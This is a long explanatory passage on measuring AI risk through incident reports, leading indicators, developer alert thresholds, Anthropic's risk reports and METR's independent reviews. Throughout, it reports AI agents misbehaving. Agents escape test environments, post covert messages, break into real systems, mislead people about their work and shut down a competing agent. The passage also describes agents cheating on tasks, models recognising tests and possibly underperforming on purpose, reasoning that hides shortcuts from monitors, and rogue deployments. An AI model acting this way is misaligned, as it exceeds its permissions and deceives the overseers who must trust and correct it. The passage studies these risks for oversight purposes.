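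The AI Incident Database has more specific cases, including two that Atherton lists from early July 2026. In one, a language model reportedly ran a ransomware operation that targeted a live database. In the other, an attacker reportedly used AI to help break into a cloud-computing system for extortion.

After the test incidents, investigators could read what the agents had written at each step, but these entries contain far less detail. The summary of the police warning doesn't give the number of attacks or estimate how many would have happened without AI, so it can't show how fast the threat is growing. The warning is also weak evidence that agents are escaping control, because hackers were directing the agents involved.

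### How much follows from an incident?

A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible, and it can also cast doubt on an estimate of how likely that failure is. Suppose a developer had estimated that an agent would break out of its test environment once in a million runs, and it broke out within the first 10,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would have been only about 1 per cent.

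An incident can also show which safeguards failed and which worked. At AISI, a cautious volunteer stopped the harmful code, and AISI concedes that several cases were close calls. A company that depends on such a person learns from the incident that it also needs a technical barrier.

Incidents provide much less information about failures that nobody has noticed. If reviewers find F failures and spot each one with probability d, the true number is roughly F / d. Anthropic has not published a value of d for its search. A developer could estimate it by planting known failures in the records. If reviewers found 40 of 50 planted cases, d would be 0.8, and finding six real failures would imply a total of seven or eight. For this estimate to be valid, the planted cases would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

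There are signs that more incidents remained to be found. In a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026), a US senator alleges that the company's agents posted nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks before the company noticed. The senator also cites an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. In November, the OECD's monitor added an entry about an OpenAI agent that had breached an Australian health department's website in June.

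It is harder still to get from small incidents to the chance of a disaster. One approach assumes that the number of incidents falls steadily as the damage rises:

N(more than x) = N₀ × (x / x₀)^(−a)

Here N₀ is the number of incidents that cause more than x₀ of damage, and a sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose there have been 100 incidents that each cost over $1 million. If a is 0.5, the expected number of losses above $10 billion over the same period is 1. It falls to 0.01 if a is 1, and to 0.0001 if a is 1.5. A short record of mostly small losses isn't enough to tell reliably which of these values is right.

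The formula also assumes that disasters have the same causes as small incidents. That may be reasonable for data theft, but a biological attack requires materials and laboratory work that the summer's incidents did not involve.

### What aviation does with near misses

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

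The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power over their licences. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about dangers. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can demand records but cannot punish anyone.

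At OpenAI in May, as at United, one team saw the warning but the people who needed it did not. A confidential reporting system for AI would give employees somewhere else to send such observations, and would let a rival company check for the same problem before it had an incident. Anthropic began looking for the problem only because OpenAI had disclosed it publicly.

AI also has no equivalent of the safety board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour as outside researchers, but report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a total of six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they wrote. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that nobody examined the incident without OpenAI's consent, and that no US agency has both the authority and the expertise to do so. Some governments are introducing duties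 to report serious incidents, which is different from having them independently investigated.

Public reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that they rarely include an agent's written reasoning or browsing history, which may contain sensitive information. Only the written reasoning showed that Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as real.

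Aviation's voluntary reports do not measure how often near misses happen, because some pilots report more readily than others. But airlines can compare accidents with flights and hours flown, and use flight recorders to find events that crews did not report. AI developers record how much people use their models, but they seldom publish those figures alongside incidents.

Even a careful report can lack important information, as with Incident 1828. In late October 2026, agents run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available models. Epoch did not name the models because it could not verify which ones were involved, so other companies reading the report cannot tell whether they are using the same ones.

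## What makes an indicator a useful alarm?

Incident reports reach a safety team only after something has gone wrong or nearly has. To act sooner, the team needs a *leading indicator*, a quantity that changes before the harm occurs. A *lagging indicator* measures harm that has already happened. For the company with the coding agent, the number of deleted databases is a lagging indicator. The rate at which the agent attempts commands outside its permissions is a leading indicator, but only if such attempts become more common before a deletion. The same number can be both, depending on the harm. For example, a rise in small data thefts comes too late for the victims but may give warning of a large theft.

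Some official thresholds are lagging indicators too. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches one critical level only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up. For earlier warning, Google also watches RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that take people several hours each. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that these tasks are only a narrow part of a researcher's work, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up the whole field. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the model might still fail at the rest of the job.

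### Danger and protection

A key risk indicator follows the danger, while a *key control indicator* shows how well a safeguard works. The company might plant destructive commands among the agent's real ones and record the share that its filter blocks. It needs both kinds of indicator because

harmful commands that get through = commands issued × (1 − share blocked)

Suppose the agent issues one destructive command in every 10,000 sessions and the filter blocks 90 per cent of them, so about one gets through every 100,000 sessions. If a new model issues destructive commands four times as often, the filter must block 97.5 per cent to keep the risk the same. A company that tracked only the filter's block rate would see a steady 90 per cent while four times as many commands got through.

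The number of blocked commands is a poor substitute for either indicator because it falls both when the agent improves and when the filter breaks.

### Four tests of an indicator

A good alarm tracks the risk, moves early enough, is hard to game and has a response attached. Few indicators pass all four tests, as the company's options show:

| Indicator | Tracks the risk? | Moves early enough? | Hard to game? | Response |
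|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases deleted in a year | Yes | No | Yes, because customers notice | Restore the backups |
| Score on a public programming benchmark | Loosely | Yes | No, because developers can train on similar tasks | None agreed |
| Attempted commands outside permissions | Probably | Usually | Only if nobody trains the agent against the log | Take away the live passwords |
| Share of planted commands blocked | Only the safeguard's part | Yes | Only if the planted commands stay secret | Require a person's approval |

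An indicator can be gamed unintentionally. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Training had made the model's reasoning a less reliable indicator, so a monitor reading it would have shown an improvement while the problem became harder to see.

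An alarm also needs someone with the authority to act on it. At OpenAI in May 2026, the warning did not reach the people who needed it, but the company reacted much faster in August. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded one night that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its Astra model, and by the next day it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Because it had set the threshold in advance, it did not first have to debate whether the result mattered.

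### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are correct, or about 16 per cent. In general,

P(dangerous, given an alarm) = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

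where b is the *base rate*, or share of all models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f is the share of safe models that it flags. The low figure is mainly due to the base rate. If 1 model in 5 were dangerous, the same test would be right 69 per cent of the time.

Acting on an alarm can be sensible even when the alarm is probably false. Suppose a delay for further checks costs $20 million and prevents $500 million of harm if the model is dangerous. Without a test, the expected harm is $10 million (2 per cent of $500 million), so a delay isn't worth its cost. If a test raises no alarm, the expected harm falls to about $1 million. If it raises one, the expected harm rises to about $78 million, even though five alarms in six are false. The test therefore improves the decision, because after an alarm a delay is worth its cost.

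The developer can also respond in stages, starting with a more expensive test of the flagged models. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will flag about 26 of the 116 models, of which 16 (62 per cent) will be dangerous. But the two tests together miss about four dangerous models, twice as many as the first test alone, because a dangerous model is now missed if either test fails to flag it.

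Missed alarms are harder to study than false ones because nobody investigates a model that passed. Several tests may also miss a danger for the same reason. If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, more tests of the same kind won't help. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on the model, notes that Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models did, and that the evidence on how much this affected the results is mixed.

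### How early the alarm must sound

A correct alarm can still come too late, as in the earlier example of the company that needed six months to hand work back to its engineers. The same calculation applies to a developer building safeguards. If a capability doubles every D months, safeguards take B months to build and testers run the test every T months, then

alarm level = dangerous level × 2^(−(B + T) / D)

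With the same figures as before (a doubling time of four months, six months of building and a test every two months), the alarm must sound at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the danger began when an agent could complete 80-hour tasks, the alarm would have to sound at 20-hour tasks.

The right level for the alarm depends on the growth rate. METR's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons has fallen from seven months to about 3.6. An assessor who relied on the older figure would set the alarm at 45 per cent of the dangerous level. At the newer rate, the model would go from there to the dangerous level in about four months. Up to two of those months could pass before the next test, which could leave only two months to do work that takes six.

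Testers must also allow for underestimating the model. If attackers could get 50 per cent more out of it than testers did, the alarm should sound at about 17 per cent of the dangerous level instead of 25. Each such margin causes more false alarms. The developer could avoid some of them by building the safeguards in advance. It would then need to allow only for the two months between tests and could set the alarm at 71 per cent.

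This arithmetic works for quantities that can keep doubling, such as time horizons, but not for most benchmark scores. A model that solves half the puzzles in a test is not necessarily half as dangerous as one that solves them all, so developers have to rely more on judgement when they set an alarm on a score.

### Canaries

Before setting a threshold, someone has to decide what to measure. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing indicators. Experts first list the milestones on the way to some major change. They then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would make the second easier. The "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks to something important.

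One of their examples is voter manipulation. Researchers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what limits them. If they said that targets stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot, experts in language and machine learning would map the advances that could make bots more convincing. One canary might be sentiment analysis, software's ability to recognise the emotion in a text. Regulators could then monitor research on it, and citizens could debate what to allow before more convincing bots arrived.

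Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of the method on the broader question of what AI would need to match an average adult at economically useful thinking. They used interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning at the time. An early version, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, lists more than 30 missing abilities and picks two canaries. One is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, which they thought would help a system keep learning and revise old conclusions. The 2021 article, also based on 25 interviews, adds a third canary, the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen.

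The researchers drew both graphs themselves, without the group of experts that the method requires, and left a full trial to others. They listed grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning among the abilities AI lacked, and AI has since improved enormously at all three. Researchers could now check whether that progress followed the arrows in the graphs.

The method is useful because it looks for signals long before any model is dangerous. It also requires experts to explain why one advance should lead to another, which a forecast of dates does not. But someone would still have to design a test for a canary such as "flexible memory", choose a threshold and decide how to respond when it is reached. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a few false alarms to a missed one, so they would set a low bar for calling something a canary. They also acknowledge that the method assumes a delay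 between the canary and the advances that follow. If one breakthrough quickly leads to the rest, the canary gives little warning. A good map of these advances might also speed up the dangerous research by showing where to work.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a *critical capability level* as the minimum ability a model would need to cause that harm. The laboratory sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level, leaving a safety buffer, and runs "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model reaches the threshold. Experts then examine how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response, usually stronger safeguards.

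The clearest record of an alarm in use is in cybersecurity, where the indicator is 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counts as solving it. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alarm in 2025, and Google's 2.5 models solved six of the 12. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found unintended shortcuts in two of those, but Google's experts counted them anyway because they thought the model could probably have solved both without the shortcuts.

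Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and commissioned harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, so Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level. Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a copy of Google's document. Mowshowitz reports that by October 2026 Google could no longer rule out that Argon had reached several of Google's thresholds.

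A sensible way to handle false alarms is to use an easy test as the alarm and a harder one to check it. But a score of zero out of 13 gives little idea of how much time is left. A model that fails at the last stage of every attack gets the same score as one that fails at the first. Counting completed stages would make the harder test a better leading indicator.

Google's definition of an alert threshold also leaves out the time needed to build safeguards. The threshold is meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment, so it covers only the time between tests. In the worked example, the alarm would be set at 71 per cent of the dangerous level and might go off just as the model became dangerous. Google can partly make up for this by delaying the release, since its framework requires it to judge the remaining risk acceptable first. A delay gives less protection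 if someone steals the model or a rival releases a similar one.

In April 2026 Google added *tracked capability levels* to its Frontier Safety Framework, which are meant to catch significant but less than severe harm at a lower level of ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes these levels but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement.

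### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, use a simpler scheme. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of it. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line and much stricter checks for those above it.

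Assessors draw the lines by considering where someone would use the model, who or what could cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. In biology, one red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The indicators include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

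Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception or for copying themselves to other machines. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

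The persuasion result shows a weakness of the scheme. If most models are rated yellow, a regulator can't use the colour to decide which to examine first, and developers may come to treat yellow as normal. The warning could still be correct, since most models may be persuasive enough to need safeguards.

Organisations can also set their thresholds at very different levels. In Google's persuasion study of 610 participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than written arguments did on most measures, but Google found that neither model came close to its alert threshold. The two organisations used different tests and mostly different models, so neither result disproves the other, but readers can't treat "yellow" and "alert" as the same level of danger.

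The response is the least certain part of the Chinese scheme. Shanghai AI Lab was testing other organisations' models, so it had no power to restrict them. Anyone could already download 13 of the 18 models, which made a controlled release impossible. For such models, the alarm has to come before publication. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a framework specifically for them, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues.

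### Moving the threshold

A developer whose model sets off an alarm can add safeguards or decide that the alarm was too sensitive. Google's framework allows both, and the response may include changing the alert threshold if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level.

There can be good reasons to raise a threshold. The first thresholds were partly guesswork, and a test that flags every new model wastes experts' time. But raising a threshold after the alarm has sounded also suits a company that wants to release its model, and it can greatly reduce the warning time. In the worked example, moving the alarm from a quarter to half of the dangerous level loses one doubling, or four months, of warning. With a test every two months, the developer might then have only two months left to build safeguards that take six.

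Google's biological and chemical alarm shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a change to an alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in 2025. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later analysis ruled this out. Google then revised its framework to focus on the additional harm a model might cause in the world, and found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology problems.

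The revision may well have been an improvement, because written tests can exaggerate how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. Google also kept its safeguards, so the change did not immediately reduce protection. Google could have made the change easier to trust by also reporting whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alarm.

A change of category can be just as hard to interpret. In November 2025, Google had an exploratory critical level for models able to understand their situation and avoid basic oversight well enough that they might seriously undermine human control. In April 2026, it gave almost the same definition to one of its new tracked levels, which rank lower and do not require a safety case. But the response is now clearer, because the earlier version had no explicit rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, and the new one requires regular risk assessments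 that cover Google's internal use of the model.

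## How do developers argue that overall risk is low, and who checks?

A model that triggers a warning for one capability, such as hacking, may still add little overall risk if it seldom misbehaves, if safeguards would stop it, or if the damage would be small. A developer can set out these reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A *risk report* is a developer's published assessment of the overall risk from its models, given its safeguards.

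### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, developers start with a main claim and divide it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each one. The company with the coding agent might claim that the agent will not permanently destroy the order database this year. It could argue that the agent can't obtain passwords it hasn't been given (capability), that it rarely tries to delete live data (behaviour), that a filter would block the command if it did try (safeguards), and that backups would restore the data if the filter failed (consequences).

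How the claims fit together matters as much as the evidence for each. Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure of each of four independent claims. If the argument needs all four to be true, the company can be only 66 per cent sure of the conclusion. If any one would be enough to prevent the loss, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. But if the evidence for all four comes from the same activity log, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the log is badly incomplete, the chance that they all fail could be about 5 per cent, which is 500 times as high.

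Anthropic published a trial version of such an argument in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. For each route to catastrophe, Anthropic stated how much reassurance came from the models' abilities, their goals and tendencies, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and features of that route. The evidence was strong against plans that needed long, reliable and undetected work, but weaker against one-off actions, because occasional errors ruin a long plan far more often than a single step, as in the 20-step experiment.

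Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* covered the whole company, including models that only its staff could use. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from entirely new chemical or biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It considered both how much its models added to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Considering the second helps account for the way many small increases can add up to a large total.

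### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* is 186 pages long and describes the situation as of 15 July. Its longest argument concerns misalignment in two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Accidental mistakes don't count, so this part of the report would leave out an agent that deleted a database because it confused two names.

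Anthropic then lists eight pathways to catastrophe, which fall into four pairs. A misaligned model might weaken safety research, prepare the way for a future misaligned model, operate outside its developer's control, or undermine other AI companies and governments. Anthropic sets aside harm that takes some other path and misalignment that somebody created on purpose. It divides the remaining risk into three kinds:

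- *Known misalignment* is misbehaviour that Anthropic already has reason to think exists.
- *Unknown pervasive misalignment* would affect a model in so many situations that it should show up in training or testing.
- *Unknown context-dependent misalignment* would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

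This is true by definition, so the argument depends on the values of the factors, which Anthropic rates in words. Its eight main claims supply most of them. The last column shows what would happen to each claim if models were good at hiding misbehaviour:

| Anthropic's claim | Part of the argument | If models can hide misbehaviour well |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Support for most other claims | False |
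| 2. Known misalignment has low expected harm | Harm | Weaker, because the known part may be only the visible part |
| 3. Severe, pervasive, unknown misalignment is very unlikely | Chance that it exists | Much weaker, because tests could have missed it |
| 4. Severe, context-dependent, unknown misalignment has low expected harm | Chance and harm together | Much weaker, for the same reason |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Share prevented | Much weaker, because staff must first notice an attempt |
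| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for unknown pervasive misalignment | Share prevented | Weaker |
| 7. The eight pathways cover enough of the danger | Other pathways | Weaker where it relies on detection |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Misalignment created on purpose | Weaker, because an engineered flaw could stay hidden |

Anthropic uses *covert capabilities* to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on. Claims 2 to 6 all rely on Claim 1's assumption about these capabilities, much as the claims about the coding agent all relied on one log, so they are less independent than they look. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic itself says many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

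Mowshowitz accepts Claim 1 for now but disputes several others. Against Claim 6, he argues that if pervasive misalignment had escaped detection, Anthropic would misunderstand its models so badly that its safeguards would be unlikely to work either. He also thinks context-dependent misalignment could be at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

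He objects to Claim 7 because Anthropic planned specifically for the eight pathways, so those preparations don't show how well it would handle a ninth. The summer's incidents at OpenAI support his objection. Most of the harm there was a side effect of agents trying to complete their tasks, whereas Anthropic's pathways mainly describe deliberate harm.

### When does finding nothing count as evidence?

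Much of Anthropic's argument rests on not having observed severe misalignment. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned before anyone checks, and d the chance that the checks would reveal it. If they find nothing,

P(misaligned, given that checks found nothing) = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10 per cent. If the checks would catch nine cases in ten, finding nothing lowers the estimate to 1.1 per cent. If they would catch half, it falls to 5.3 per cent, and if they would catch only one in ten, it falls only to 9.1 per cent. Claim 1 matters so much because d is low for a model with strong covert capabilities.

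Even moderate doubt about Claim 1 changes the estimate noticeably. If there is an 80 per cent chance that d is 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.1, the estimate after a clean result is 2.8 per cent. About 70 per cent of that remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model can hide.

The main evidence for Claim 1 is that models did badly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions. Mowshowitz points out that a model skilled at hiding might also recognise such a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic can reply that its models have improved gradually, so if they were learning to deceive testers, the testers should have caught clumsy attempts first. The February report used this gradual improvement as evidence. The argument is reasonable as long as each model resembles the last, but the August report lists among its limitations sudden changes in larger models and the possibility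 that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Claim 3 has a similar problem. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, the training process, and tests of the finished models. Two of them, taken alone, support only "somewhat unlikely". Four independent arguments that each halved the odds of misalignment would together cut them to a sixteenth, but if all four depended entirely on the same ability to notice misbehaviour, together they might only halve the odds.

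Anthropic's record of noticing misbehaviour is mixed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic didn't know about this incident when it made Opus 4.6 the focus of its February report. The absence of a known incident was therefore weak evidence before anyone had searched the right records, though the incident doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

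Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the four incidents again, and no others as severe. This is much better evidence, because the search had known cases to find. But a method that catches only 47 per cent of cases would find all four about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't establish a very high detection rate. It is also weak evidence about misbehaviour that a model has tried to conceal.

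### Why the rating rose

In April 2026, between the two risk reports, Anthropic assessed an earlier model called Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's rating as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating for misalignment was "low".

Anthropic's claims alone would have supported a rating of "very low" for the three kinds of misalignment it analysed, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of the analysis. Raising a rating for this reason makes sense. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a risk is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the reasoning is wrong and the risk is 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the original estimate.

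The new models' behaviour gave some grounds for doubt. The Japanese outlet ITmedia reports in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* that Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent in controlled tests, and that results from cybersecurity tests also contributed to the higher rating. The break-in at Hugging Face had made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to see. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records from the UK's AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions.

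Mowshowitz notes that Claim 8 would have ruled out a "very low" rating for total risk anyway. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

The two ratings also don't measure quite the same thing. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but left them out in August. The rating rose even though Anthropic was counting fewer causes of harm.

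### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the first trial report. Its access and verdicts have varied:

| Date | Subject | Main material from Anthropic | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to questions | Found faults in the reasoning |
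| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Some non-public material | The report did not adequately support "very low" |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, but the evidence was far from adequate |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Extensive internal data and the private version of the report | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

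METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was its most detailed look at a developer's evidence until then. In March 2026, METR (2026) also questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect the problems they were meant to find. METR could draw on its own measurements of Claude models for that review, so it did not rely entirely on what Anthropic chose to share. Anthropic revised its report during the process, and METR also reviewed the new version.

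Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully. In May, METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this argument ignored faster progress short of full automation, and that some of the evidence came from a survey. If AI lets a developer's researchers work twice as fast, dangerous capabilities could arrive in half the time, even if it replaces none of those researchers. METR published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, but still thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

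A conclusion can be correct even if the argument for it is poor. The company with the coding agent might say its database is safe because nobody has reported a problem. The database may well be safe, but there would also be no reports if nobody was checking.

METR made a similar criticism in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

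This disagreement about reasons matters more than the agreement about the rating. Good safeguards might keep working for the next model, but limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve. At their recent rate of growth, time horizons would roughly triple in the six months that can pass between risk reports.

The November review came closest to disputing a developer's decision as well as its argument. Anthropic's policy sets the level at a doubling of progress compared with the period before AI assistance, and the company had concluded that progress had not doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by 15 July. The plausible range of its estimate for the following months includes values below and above a doubling, so the evidence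 does not settle the question.

### Four companies at once

All of these reviews started from arguments Anthropic wrote. METR made its own assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It asked whether the agents could start a *rogue deployment*, in which they operate inside a company without its permission.

METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. *Means* are the harmful actions an agent can carry out, *motive* covers the reasons it might try, and *opportunity* depends on whether the company's safeguards would let it succeed. An agent would need all three, so strong evidence that one is missing would be enough for reassurance. Anthropic's formula covers much the same factors in a different order, but METR could compare four companies and test some of their internal models itself.

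URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), reports that METR examined 44 documented cases of misalignment and concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very robust. METR also found that the agents cheated in 16 per cent of their successes on hard tasks. Cheating shows that agents sometimes break rules to complete a task, but it is only indirect evidence that they would try to escape control.

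The finding is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same months, because a small deployment that staff can shut down is far less serious than a catastrophe. But here too, the reassurance was based mostly on what agents could not yet do. The incidents at OpenAI began only two months after the period that METR assessed.

METR left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so its verdict does not cover all misalignment risk. It called the exercise a pilot and described several limits on its independence. Companies could withdraw without the public being told, and METR needs good relations with them for future access. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but none could edit METR's conclusions. METR said that no company had redacted information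 important to METR's conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

If companies with bad results are more likely to use the option to withdraw, those that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole. Even if no company withdrew, readers can't rule out this bias, because they can't tell whether a missing company refused to take part, withdrew, or was never asked.

### How independent are the reviewers?

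Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has inside the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR staff would probably have to step aside if they were held to the standards for financial auditors.

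Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the November assessment's co-authors during the project. The researcher declined, and METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw from the work. METR also said that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, and that it takes no money from AI companies. This reduces financial pressure on reviewers, but they may still hesitate to criticise friends or a possible employer.

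Anthropic had the right to block the October review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But a veto makes favourable reviews less informative. If half of all reviews were critical and a company blocked half of those, the public would see two favourable reviews for every critical one. Critical reviews don't benefit from this selection, so METR's criticisms of Anthropic are more credible than its agreement.

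Anthropic changed the terms on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, there are three levels of access. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, and evaluators at the lowest level still need permission to publish.

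Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because Anthropic can end that access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. Anthropic's policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Laws that require audits would take some of this choice away from developers.

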